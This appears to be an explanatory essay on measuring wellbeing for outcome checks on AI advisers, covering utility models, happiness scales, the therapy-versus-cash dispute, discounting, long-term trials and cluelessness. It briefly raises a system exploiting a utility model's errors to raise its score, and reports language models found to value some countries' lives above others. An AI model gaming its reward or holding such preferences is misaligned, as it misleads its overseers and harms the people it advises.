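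Hedonists would prefer to measure momentary affect, or how good or bad someone feels at a particular time. Researchers can do this by prompting people on their phones at random moments, and the question about yesterday's happiness is an easier but rougher substitute. An AI adviser scored on affect may give different advice from one scored on life satisfaction. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010) found that Americans with higher incomes rated their lives more highly at every level of income, but that their daily emotions stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. Given those results, an adviser scored on affect would have had little reason to help someone on $90,000 earn more, while one scored on life satisfaction would have had a good reason. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) later found that daily happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among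 the least happy, so new research can change the advice that follows from a measure.

### Learning a measure from comparisons

Surveys cover only the situations people are actually in. To score any situation that someone can describe, researchers have trained models on people's comparisons.

The utilitarian part of ETHICS, the benchmark on which Singh's model lost accuracy, was an early attempt. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had online workers write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the United States. In one pair, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. Other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded those with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

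The model reads one scenario at a time and produces a single number, its utility U. No worker ever supplies such a number. Training uses only the order of each pair, through a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log σ(U(better) − U(worse)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the difference between the two utilities into a probability that the model has the order right. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the better scenario's utility is higher by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training changes the network to reduce the loss, which raises the utility of scenarios people preferred and lowers that of the others.

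The best model ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On a harder set, filtered to remove superficial clues, it got 67.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues also examined the utilities assigned by another of their models, and some were absurd. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, winning $101,000 scored 14.9 and winning $101,101 scored 11.5. The model gave a higher utility to the death of everyone on Earth than to being in a severe car accident. A model can get most ordinary pairs right and still make errors like these, and a system trained to raise the score that model gives it might find them. A later section discusses this problem.

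Two years later, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, applied the same method to video. They hoped that video recommendation services could consider how viewers feel as well as how long they watch. Their dataset, Video to Valence, has 26,670 silent clips averaging about 14 seconds. Nine workers compared the clips in each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed.

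The best model picked the more pleasant clip in 86.7% of pairs. Given lists of three or four clips, it got the whole order right 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Most of this success depended on earlier training in recognising human actions. Without that training, accuracy on pairs was 63.4%. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to predict the rankings from viewers' reports of their emotions. Reports of joy alone gave 51% accuracy, barely better than chance, but reports of all 27 emotions gave 89.6%.

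These accuracies probably overstate the models' ability, because both teams removed the comparisons on which people disagreed. Whether to leave a secure job is the kind of comparison they would have removed. Mazeika and colleagues also warn that their annotators may not represent other cultures, and they discourage using the data in deployed systems.

Developers also use the same loss to train the reward models behind chatbots, but on people's preferences between answers, not on the pleasantness of situations. In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 label scenes from 134 text-based games, including for harm to other characters' wellbeing, to measure how much harm a game-playing agent did. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and a different group of colleagues studied language models' own preferences by asking the models to choose between pairs of outcomes and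 fitting utilities to the choices. The larger models had more coherent preferences, some of them alarming, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others. These utilities describe what a model favours, which is not evidence about what is good for anyone. Researchers now also ask general-purpose language models to predict people's life satisfaction directly, and a later section describes the results.

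No ranking of this kind shows how much better one scenario is than another. If we stretch the top half of the utility scale to twice its length, every pair stays in the same order, so the rankings fit both versions equally well. The gaps between the fitted numbers reflect how confidently the model can order two scenarios, not how much better one is. An outcome check needs the size of the difference, because Jackson's doctor can't choose sensibly between the drugs knowing only that a cure is better than partial relief and partial relief is better than death.

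### How far apart are the answers?

Survey answers have the same limitation. Suppose a survey lets people call themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Everyone in group X answers "pretty happy", while half of group Y answers "not too happy" and the other half "very happy". Comparing the groups' averages requires turning these answers into numbers.

| Scores for the three answers | Average of X | Average of Y | Happier group |
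|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Y |
| 0, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | X |

All three sets of scores preserve the order of the answers. They differ in how large the step from "pretty" to "very" happy is compared with the step below it, and the answers contain no information about that.

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that the problem is general. Such answers alone can establish that one group is happier on average only under conditions that Bond and Lang think are unlikely ever to hold. Their empirical appendix (Bond and Lang, 2018) gives the conditions for a scale with three answers. For group A to be certainly happier than group B, nobody in A may give the lowest answer and nobody in B the highest. The share of A giving the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one, "pretty happy". This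 last condition is necessary because the middle answer is "a very broad category", as Bond told Purdue University (2019). All of A's pretty happy people might be only just pretty happy, while all of B's are nearly very happy. None of the comparisons Bond and Lang examined met the conditions.

Researchers often get round this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Bond and Lang show that the ranking is still not safe unless the two groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A appears happier. But we could stretch the upper end of the scale by replacing each happiness level h with e raised to the power c × h, where a larger c means more stretching. Nobody changes places, but a group's average becomes

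average = exp(c × mean + c² × variance ÷ 2)

With c = 1, A's average is about 4.48 and B's is about 5.05, so B is now happier. Any c above about 0.45 reverses the ranking. That threshold isn't extreme, since making these distributions as skewed as American incomes would take a c of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. If the group with the lower mean had the smaller spread, we could reverse the ranking by stretching the lower end instead.

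Bond and Lang used transformations like this to reverse well-known findings in nine areas of research, including the effects of marriage and disability. One of these findings was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans did not report being happier as the country grew richer. When the data allowed, they also tested the assumption that different groups use the answer options in the same way, and rejected it every time.

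Bond and Lang proved that reversals are possible, and Caspar Kaiser and his co-authors asked how often they are likely to occur. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2021) argues that people use the scales in a roughly linear way, and finds reversals impossible or implausible for many demographic variables in German data.

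Their test cuts the scale at every possible point. If one group has a larger share of its people above the cut every time, no choice of scores can make the other group's average higher. Groups X and Y fail the test because cutting just above "not too happy" puts all of X and half of Y on the better side, while cutting just below "very happy" puts none of X and half of Y there. The test covers only the choice of scores, not Bond and Lang's worry about differences hidden within an answer. Later experiments with finer scales suggested that those differences matter little in practice.

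In those experiments, reported in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States what they meant by their answers. After rating their lives from 0 to 10, people moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they thought the numbers were. Kaiser and Lepinteur gave each person a non-linearity score, from 0 for equal steps to 1 for a scale with a single jump. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and the average score was 0.17. Three other methods mostly gave similar or lower figures, so the researchers treat 0.20 as a rough upper limit on the average.

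On a scale with three answers, a non-linearity of 0.20 would mean that one step was 1.5 times as large as the other. We can use this to see which conclusions are fragile. If 55% of group Y were not too happy and 45% were very happy, group X would be happier than Y assuming equal steps, but a non-linearity of just over 0.10 would reverse that ranking. If the split were 65% to 35%, reversing the ranking would take a non-linearity of more than 0.30, which would be hard to believe if people use short scales as they use long ones.

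Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some choice of scores could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, which supports Bond and Lang's argument, but plausible choices could reverse only about 25%. Plausible choices reversed almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Results from experiments and policy reforms were also harder to reverse than others. However, about 85% of the results that only just reached significance could lose it under plausible choices.

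The sizes of effects are much less certain than their signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the harm of unemployment with the benefit of income across nine studies. If the steps between points on the wellbeing scale are equal, data from 1.2 million Americans imply that a person on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps are unequal to a plausible degree, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000. The ratio of the two effects varied even more in the other studies.

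A city that wants to know whether home visits make people happier can therefore be fairly confident in a clear result. If it wants to know from separate trials whether visits do more good than cheaper buses, it has to compare the sizes of two effects. It would do better to test the two policies against each other in one trial, because it would then need only the sign of the difference between them. Even then, the result depends on people using the scale in similar ways, or on the differences in how they use it averaging out. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, discusses this assumption in *The comparability of subjective scales*.

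### Therapy or cash

The institute has also been on one side of the most detailed public dispute over a welfare comparison. The charity StrongMinds treats depression, mostly among women in Uganda and Zambia, with group therapy led by people with little clinical training. GiveDirectly gives cash to very poor households. In 2021 the institute estimated that a dollar given to StrongMinds did 12 times as much for wellbeing as one given to GiveDirectly. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, later put the figure at 2.3.

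The institute estimated both numbers from trials. It first averaged the effects that the trials had found, in standard deviations. Most therapy trials had measured symptoms of depression, so it assumed that an improvement of one standard deviation in symptoms equaled one standard deviation of life satisfaction, and converted this into points on the 0–10 scale. It then estimated how quickly the benefit fades, added up the benefit over the years, and divided the total by the cost.

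The evidence on cash transfers was strong. The institute's researchers and their colleagues had reviewed 45 studies with about 117,000 participants, and found that wellbeing and mental health had improved by an average of about 0.1 standard deviations roughly two years later. The therapy trials reported larger effects but were fewer and smaller. In one of the most striking, a trial of group therapy in rural Uganda by Bolton and colleagues (2003), the share of people with major depression fell from 86% to 6.5% among those offered therapy, and from 94% to 55% among those who were not.

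| Date | Estimate by | StrongMinds relative to cash | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Happier Lives Institute | 12 times | Counted recipients only |
| February 2022 | Happier Lives Institute | 9 times | Added the rest of the household |
| Early 2023 | Happier Lives Institute | 7.5 times | Corrected the household effect of therapy |
| March 2023 | GiveWell | 2.3 times | Smaller household effect, discounts for bias and for weaker results outside trials |
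| November 2023 | Happier Lives Institute | 3.7 times | Larger review of trials, stricter corrections |
| November 2024 | Happier Lives Institute | 5.3 times | Newer evidence and a lower cost per patient |

The first two revisions were about whose welfare to count. When a mother recovers from depression, her children may be happier too, but money helps a whole household more directly. The institute estimated that each other household member gained 53% as much as the recipient from therapy and 86% as much from cash. In a household of five, counting everyone multiplies the benefit of therapy by 1 + 4 × 0.53, or about 3.1, and the benefit of cash by about 4.4. Counting families therefore raised the estimated benefit of both programmes, but it raised the benefit of cash more.

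The 53% came from only three trials. James Snowden, a former GiveWell researcher, pointed out that the institute had misread one of them and that others had tested therapies meant to help the patient's family as well. The institute cut the figure to 38%, which lowers the household multiplier from 3.1 to about 2.5.

GiveWell thought even this was too high. It also argued that people who have received free therapy may tell interviewers what they think the charity wants to hear, that journals are more likely to publish trials with impressive results, and that a large programme usually works less well than the small trials that inspired it. It doubted that relieving depression improves life satisfaction as much as the institute assumed. The institute replied that several of these discounts were matters of judgment with little evidence behind them. That was true, but assuming no discount would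 also have been a judgment. The institute's November 2023 estimate was much closer to GiveWell's than to the institute's first estimate.

Later evidence was less favourable to therapy than the early trials. Baird, Özler and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of StrongMinds' method with adolescent girls in Uganda and found small effects on depression. The method may work better for adult women, who are most of the charity's patients, but the result made the largest early estimates hard to defend. Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro (2020) had already compared therapy directly with cash in Kenya, randomly assigning 5,756 people to receive cash, a different five-week therapy programme, both, or neither. A year later the cash had improved psychological wellbeing and the therapy had no measurable effect. However, the cash transfer was worth $1,076 after adjusting for local prices, so the trial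 did not compare equal spending.

Estimates for cash changed too. In late 2024 GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's main programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, partly because the money also benefits neighbours who don't receive it. GiveWell had earlier estimated that StrongMinds was 2.3 times as cost-effective as cash, so this revision would put StrongMinds below cash, although the two calculations value different things. Walker and colleagues (2025) then reported that cash transfers in Kenya had cut infant deaths by nearly half. A survey of life satisfaction would largely miss that benefit, since infants don't answer surveys and parents may never know that their child would otherwise have died.

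An AI system rewarded according to the first estimate would have learned to favour therapy about five times as strongly as one rewarded according to GiveWell's. Both organisations were careful, published their reasoning and wanted to help the same kinds of people. Better trials could settle some of their disagreements, such as how long the benefits last, but not how to weigh making a mother happier against saving a child's life.

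### Whose welfare, and how much each gain counts

The city's choice raises similar questions. Home visits would give 1,000 pensioners 0.3 points each, a total of 300 WELLBYs. If cheaper buses gave 20,000 passengers 0.02 points each, the total would be 400. A city that adds up the gains should choose the buses, although no passenger would notice much difference.

Utilitarians add up gains in this way. The Treasury does too, because it sets a fixed price per WELLBY, which makes a rise from 2 to 3 worth as much as a rise from 8 to 9. Prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. If the pensioners start at 4 and the passengers at 8, and a point counts twice as much at 4 as at 8, the visits are worth the equivalent of 600 WELLBYs and the buses 400. Other philosophers object to adding gains of such unequal size, and would say that no number of slightly cheaper journeys could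 make up for leaving one person desperately lonely.

The weight for being worse off is easy to confuse with the scale problem. One person might count a point at 4 double because they think the step from 4 to 5 improves a person's life more than the step from 8 to 9. The slider experiments are evidence about this claim, since it concerns how people use the scale. Another person might think the two steps are equally large but that we owe more to people who have less. No experiment could show that this second view is wrong, although both people would calculate 600 and 400.

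A welfare measure based on self-reports also leaves out anyone who can't be asked. Small children and people with advanced dementia can't rate their lives from 0 to 10, so someone else has to estimate their welfare or ignore it. Animals raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated the welfare ranges of several species, meaning the distance between the best and worst experiences each can have. Its central estimate for chickens was about a third of the human range, but the plausible values ran from almost zero to more than four-fifths. It also had to assume hedonism to produce these estimates.

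Better research on chickens' nervous systems and behaviour might narrow that range, but it could not show whether their suffering should count in the city's decision. If the visitors bring the pensioners a chicken lunch, a city that counts birds as well as residents has to subtract something for it, but the residents' ratings a year later would be the same whether or not the city counted birds.

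## Choosing how far ahead to look

The effects of a moral choice lead to further effects, some of them on people not yet born, so there is no fixed point at which to score the outcome, as there is at the end of a game of Go. Someone has to decide when an outcome check ends, and that decision can change the result.

### Passing after three years

Suppose a housing estate spends its repair fund on lunches and outings. For three years, residents rate their lives 0.5 points higher than they otherwise would have. Then the money runs out, and for the next 30 years damp flats and broken lifts make their ratings 0.1 points lower. A check that stops after three years records a gain of 1.5 WELLBYs per resident, so the spending passes. But the later loss is 3 WELLBYs per resident, so the net effect over all 33 years is a loss of 1.5 WELLBYs each.

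A longer trial might still miss the problem if it measured only the running total, which stays positive until year 18. Few trials last nearly that long. A survey of residents' current ratings would reveal the problem much sooner. In year 5, residents would rate themselves 0.1 points worse off, although their running total would still be 1.3 WELLBYs ahead. A checkable claim must therefore specify whether it concerns the total up to a date or the rating on that date. Training on three-year totals would favour choices that delay their costs until the fourth year.

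The verdict also depends on whether later effects count for less. With a discount rate r, an effect t years away is divided by (1 + r) to the power t. If we count each year's effect at the end of that year, the lunches come out as follows:

| Discount rate | Gain, years 1–3 | Loss, years 4–33 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 3.00 | −1.50 |
| 1.5% | 1.46 | 2.30 | −0.84 |
| 3.5% | 1.40 | 1.66 | −0.26 |
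| 4% | 1.39 | 1.54 | −0.15 |
| 5% | 1.36 | 1.33 | +0.03 |

The total changes sign at a discount rate of about 4.8%. Two people who agreed on every fact about the estate and followed the residents for all 33 years could therefore still disagree about the lunches if one discounted at 4% and the other at 5%.

### Should later welfare count for less?

Economists have good reasons to discount money. A pound today can earn interest, and people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will do less for them then. Neither reason applies to a point of life satisfaction, which can't earn interest and is supposed to measure how well someone's life is going, however rich they are. In the 2022 Green Book, the Treasury discounted most effects at 3.5% a year but health effects at 1.5%, because the lower rate leaves out the part that reflects rising incomes. The lunches fail whether their effects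 are discounted at 3.5% or 1.5%.

Discounting welfare merely because it comes later is called pure time preference, and many philosophers reject it. Frank Ramsey, who founded much of the economics of saving, called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The same cold in a damp flat is as bad for a resident in year 25 as in year 1. Even modest discount rates have large effects over long periods. At 5% a year, one death today counts as much as a billion deaths in about 425 years.

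Defenders have several replies. One is that the people affected may not be there, because the estate may be demolished or humanity may die out. The Stern Review of climate economics (2006) discounted welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for human extinction. This is sensible, but the argument is about probability, so we can apply it directly by estimating how likely people are to be there. Using a rate of 5% a year for this reason would mean assuming a four-in-five chance that nobody will be living on the estate in year 33.

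Another reply is that the discount rate should reflect what people want, and most of us are impatient. The economist William Nordhaus, who criticised Stern's low rate, argued that discount rates should match how people actually save and invest. If one resident enjoys the lunches and later puts up with the damp, there is some reason to respect her impatience. But many of the people living in the flats in year 25 will have moved in after the lunches stopped, and they never agreed to the exchange.

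The most serious argument for discounting later welfare is that morality would otherwise demand too much. Suppose a sacrifice today produced a tiny benefit every year forever. Without discounting, the benefits would add up to more than any sacrifice, so each generation might have to live in poverty for the sake of later ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought this was a good reason to favour the present. Derek Parfit replied that if there is a limit to what a generation must give up, we should say so rather than pretend that later suffering matters less. Parfit's reply seems right. If so, an outcome check should count later welfare in full, adjusted for the chance that it never happens. Anyone who wants to limit the sacrifice can state that limit separately.

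### Tennessee's pre-kindergartens

The estate example is invented, but real programmes have also looked good early and bad later. Tennessee offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from low-income families. For the school years beginning in 2009 and 2010, applicants outnumbered places at 79 sites, so researchers put the applicants' names in random order and the sites offered places from the top of the list.

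Lipsey, Farran and Hofer (2015), in *A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program*, report on 1,076 children whose parents agreed to extra testing. At the end of the prekindergarten year, those who had attended were ahead on all six tests of literacy, language and mathematics, with a combined advantage of 0.32 standard deviations. Their kindergarten teachers also rated them better prepared and better behaved in class a few months later, so the programme would easily have passed a check that ended there.

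Most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. In *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) then used state records to follow 2,990 children, 1,852 who had been offered a place in the program and 1,138 who had not. In third grade, at about age nine, the children with offers scored lower in mathematics and science. By sixth grade they were behind by 0.13 standard deviations in English and science and 0.18 in mathematics. Since kindergarten, 27.3% of them had committed a recorded disciplinary offence, compared with 23.4% of the others.

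These figures understate the effect of attending, because about 13% of the children with offers never attended and 34% of those without offers got in anyway. The offer therefore changed attendance for about 53% of children. Dividing the mathematics result by that share gives a loss of roughly a third of a standard deviation for those who attended because of the offer, about as large as the original gain.

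The evidence for the early gain is weaker than the evidence for the later loss. In the first year's group, only 24.4% of parents consented to the extra testing, and *A Reanalysis of the Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* criticised the early study for adjusting statistically for differences between the children instead of using the lottery. The later study compared children by their lottery result. But early gains are common in other programmes, and a lottery in metropolitan Atlanta showed a similar pattern. The gains there tended to fade by the end of kindergarten, and some losses appeared by fourth grade (Education Research Report, *Does universal preschool lead to better academic outcomes?*, 2025).

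Durkin and colleagues suggest that the gains faded because pre-kindergarten classes concentrate on skills with a ceiling, such as knowing the 26 letters, which other children learn soon afterwards. This is plausible, but it would leave the two groups equal, so it can't explain why the pre-kindergarten group fell behind. The researchers speculate that young children get less practice at controlling themselves in classes of 20, where adults have to keep order.

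Sixth grade may also be too early to stop measuring. The Institute for Family Studies' *Pre-K Can Be Bad for Some Kids* describes a study of an earlier Boston programme, also based on a lottery. Attending did not improve test scores, but it made children more likely to finish high school and go to college. A comparison of siblings published in 2009 found that Head Start, the federal preschool programme, had benefits in adulthood even though the test-score gains had faded. A later study found that these benefits shrank with longer follow-up and that more recent cohorts mostly did worse than their siblings.

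By the time a long check produces results, the policy it tested may no longer exist. Vanderbilt University has continued to follow the Tennessee children through high school, but the programme has changed in the meantime, partly because of the research. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the first findings contributed to a 2016 law meant to raise the quality of the classes.

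### Moving to Opportunity

The opposite mistake is to reject something whose benefits come late. Between 1994 and 1998, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in very poor parts of five cities and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group received a voucher towards private rent, which for the first year they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. The second received an ordinary housing voucher, and the third received no voucher.

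For more than a decade, researchers found no significant effect on the earnings of adults or older children, and an evaluation using data from 2008 and 2009 found none for children in general. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, studied the same families again, using tax records up to 2012. Among children under 13 at the time of the lottery, those whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48% of the families had used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children who moved was $3,477, or 31% of average earnings in the control group. Children who were 13 or older earned slightly less than those in the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

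Chetty and colleagues reran the analysis in the ways that earlier researchers had, and the effect vanished each time:

| Earnings checked | Effect of offering the restricted voucher |
|---|---|
| Under 13 at the lottery, measured from age 24 | +$1,624 |
| All children, measured from age 24 | +$303, not significant |
| Under 13 at the lottery, measured at ages 16 to 21 | −$31, not significant |

Earnings at 18 are a poor guide to earnings at 26, since a student may earn less than someone who went straight to work. The researchers also had to wait for enough data. In 2008 they would have had only 552 observations of younger children who had reached 24, too few to distinguish a large effect from none. They had predicted in advance that younger children would gain more, and the result survived a correction for the many groups that earlier studies had examined. Both make it less likely that the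 benefit came from searching through groups until one showed it.

The early studies had already found that moving improved adults' mental and physical health and their subjective wellbeing. A check based on life satisfaction would have approved the vouchers years before one based on earnings did, so how far ahead to look depends on what is being measured.

Discounting also changes how much later effects count. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a child of eight raises lifetime earnings by $302,000, but discounted at 3% a year, this gain is worth only $99,000 at the time of the move.

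### Predicting late effects from early ones

Nobody can train an AI system on results that take 20 years to arrive. Researchers in medicine and economics have the same problem, and often use a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a late one. In *The Surrogate Index*, a 2019 working paper, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang showed how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome.

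The method needs two sets of data. The first is a trial that has measured only early outcomes, and the second is an older set of records that includes both early and late ones. From the older records, researchers estimate the surrogate index:

index = the average late outcome among people with the same early outcomes and background

They then calculate the index for everyone in the trial and compare the two groups' averages. Suppose older records show that pensioners who are one point more satisfied this year are, on average, 0.4 points more satisfied ten years later. If home visits raise satisfaction by 0.3 points after one year, the predicted effect after ten years is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12 points.

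*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The groups in the trial must be comparable, which randomisation ensures. The relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the trial as in the older records. Finally, the early outcomes, together with people's background, must account for the whole effect on late outcomes. For example, once we know a pensioner's background and how satisfied she was after a year, knowing whether she received visits must not improve our prediction of her satisfaction after ten years.

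The last assumption could fail if visitors noticed an illness early, which would improve a pensioner's life in year 10 without changing her rating in year 1. It could also fail if she came to rely on the visitor and lost touch with her old friends. If losing touch lowered her later rating by 0.2 points, the true effect would be −0.08 rather than +0.12. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when an early improvement goes along with a later harm.

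The older records can also mislead. Cheerful people tend to be satisfied in both years, so much of the 0.4 may reflect temperament, which a visit doesn't change. If raising someone's satisfaction by one point now adds only 0.1 points ten years later, the effect of the visits falls to 0.03. Something similar may have happened in Tennessee. Children who know their letters early usually do well later, partly because of their home life, which teaching them letters doesn't change.

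Tests of the method have had mixed results. Athey and her co-authors applied it to a job-training experiment in California and found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to decide which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. After the first month, the method's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. By contrast, choosing subscribers directly by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice.

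Each of those tests covered one setting. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried several versions of the method on nine long-running trials in developing countries. The estimates were less noisy than those from the real long-term outcomes, but on average they were too low. This bias might do little harm when a city compares two policies that work in the same way, because both scores would be too low, but it would matter a great deal if one policy worked quickly and the other slowly.

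Technology companies have the most experience of checking early results against later ones, because they run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. However, two months is a short time for judging a moral choice, and a company's long-term interest may differ from its users'.

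The exceptions are few but worrying, because in each one the early measure favoured something that attracted or occupied people without serving them well. When Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and viewing fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's within three months. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into searching, then came back less often. An AI adviser could also attract or occupy people without serving them well, and a short check would be least reliable in those cases, where detecting the problem matters most.

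Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for finding out which surrogates work. They also report that an elaborate index often does no better than the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome of interest. For a scheme based on life satisfaction, that would mean measuring life satisfaction early, then following a sample of people for years to see how often the early measurements gave the wrong answer.

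### Forecasting decades ahead

Where there are no suitable records, someone has to forecast the late effects by judgment. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt have examined the prospects for such forecasts over very long periods, and each has also studied how well people forecast the results of trials.

A city needs to know how much difference the visits will make to its pensioners' satisfaction in 2046, not how satisfied they will be. That difference is easier to forecast in one way, because a recession would lower ratings with or without the visits, so its effect cancels out in the comparison. But the difference is usually small, and forecasters rarely find out whether they were right, since that takes a trial with a control group and many years of follow-up.

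Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that had measured effects after at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people. That is encouraging, but seven trials are too few to show how quickly accuracy declines over decades.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides broader evidence on trials in general, comparing forecasts with results across 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to the actual result. Experts in a field were no more accurate in that field than other people, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A developer should therefore average many forecasts, reduce the average to correct for overestimation, and give little weight to how confident each forecaster is.

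How much to shrink a forecast depends on how noisy it is. If we expect most policies to have little effect, and both our expectations and the forecast's errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

estimate = forecast × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

Suppose the effects of policies like home visits are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and someone forecasts a gain of 0.3. If forecasts for next year typically miss by 0.1, the estimated gain after allowing for that error is 0.15. If forecasts for 20 years ahead typically miss by 0.3, it is only 0.03. The later estimate is smaller only because the forecast is less accurate, since wellbeing is given the same value whenever it occurs.

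Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* applies this reasoning to very long periods. On its preferred, best-case figures, the estimate shrinks to 10% of the forecast after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168, equivalent to annual discount rates of about 0.4% and less than 0.1%. Rethink Priorities stresses that these numbers are highly uncertain, and if errors grew faster, estimates of late effects would shrink sooner. Even so, a fixed rate of 4% or 5% is a poor substitute for estimating the errors, because it treats every forecast alike and discounts by the same percentage every year.

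Looking far ahead is also less important when people can change course. In *Prediction*, Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen model someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment, and find that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability. A city can cancel home visits if the ratings start to fall, so a series of short checks might be enough. But it can do little to reverse the demolition of a neighbourhood, and it can't repeat a child's year at age four, so looking further ahead matters more for decisions like these.

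### Cluelessness

All of this assumes that effects beyond the horizon are small or at least roughly predictable. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond, which die away. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argues that the effects do not die away. In its example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and a hundred generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Judged by its total consequences, sparing her may have been a terrible mistake, although nobody at the time could have known.

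Ordinary choices also have effects like this. If a home visitor holds up a neighbour on the stairs for a minute, the neighbour may conceive a child slightly later that evening, with a different sperm, and so a different person will be born. That person will meet, delay and marry others, until the visit has changed who exists across much of the world. Some of these people will do great good and others great harm. A gain of 0.3 points in a pensioner's life satisfaction is tiny compared with these effects.

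Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide us, because we can foresee only a small part of the effects it tells us to care about. On his view, passing the check is almost no evidence that a choice had the best consequences overall. The check might still matter to people who think we owe special concern to those whose lives we visibly affect. They could use it to find out whether the visits helped the pensioners, without claiming anything about the next thousand years.

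In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that cases like the delay on the stairs are less troubling. We have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if the visitor calls than if she stays at home, and the same holds for other unforeseeable effects. These effects may be enormous, but they cancel in expectation, so the foreseeable ones can decide the matter. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. It gives us a reason to let a check stop at a chosen date, provided the date comes after any effects that someone has reason to predict.

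The unknown effects have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose the visit's unknown effects are worth either +1,000 or −1,000 points, with equal probability. They average zero, which leaves the foreseen gain of 0.3. If the bad outcome had a probability of 50.02% instead, the unknown effects would average −0.4 and the visit would be a mistake. In simple cases, the defence for assuming that they cancel is that we have no reason to move the probability away from 50% in either direction, even by 0.02 percentage points.

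Often we do have reasons, and they conflict. Greaves's main example is donating money for bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which changes the future size of the population. A larger population could mean more invention and more happy lives, or more pressure on land and public services. These effects are systematic, so we can't assume that they cancel by symmetry. When reasons point both ways and we don't know how to weigh them, Greaves calls our situation complex cluelessness.

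Here a single probability may be more precise than the evidence allows. If any probability from 49.9% to 50.1% seems reasonable for the good outcome in the numerical example, the choice's total expected value lies between −1.7 and +2.3. A check that stops after three years gives +0.3 because it counts all later effects as zero, but the evidence supports many other values in that range at least as well.

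Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) considers a rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities that rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Mogensen argues that, under this rule, we may be unable to conclude that an effective malaria charity is a better use of money than one that grants wishes to sick children. An outcome check that used this rule would neither pass nor fail many choices, and a training algorithm that needs a number for each choice would need another way to assign one.

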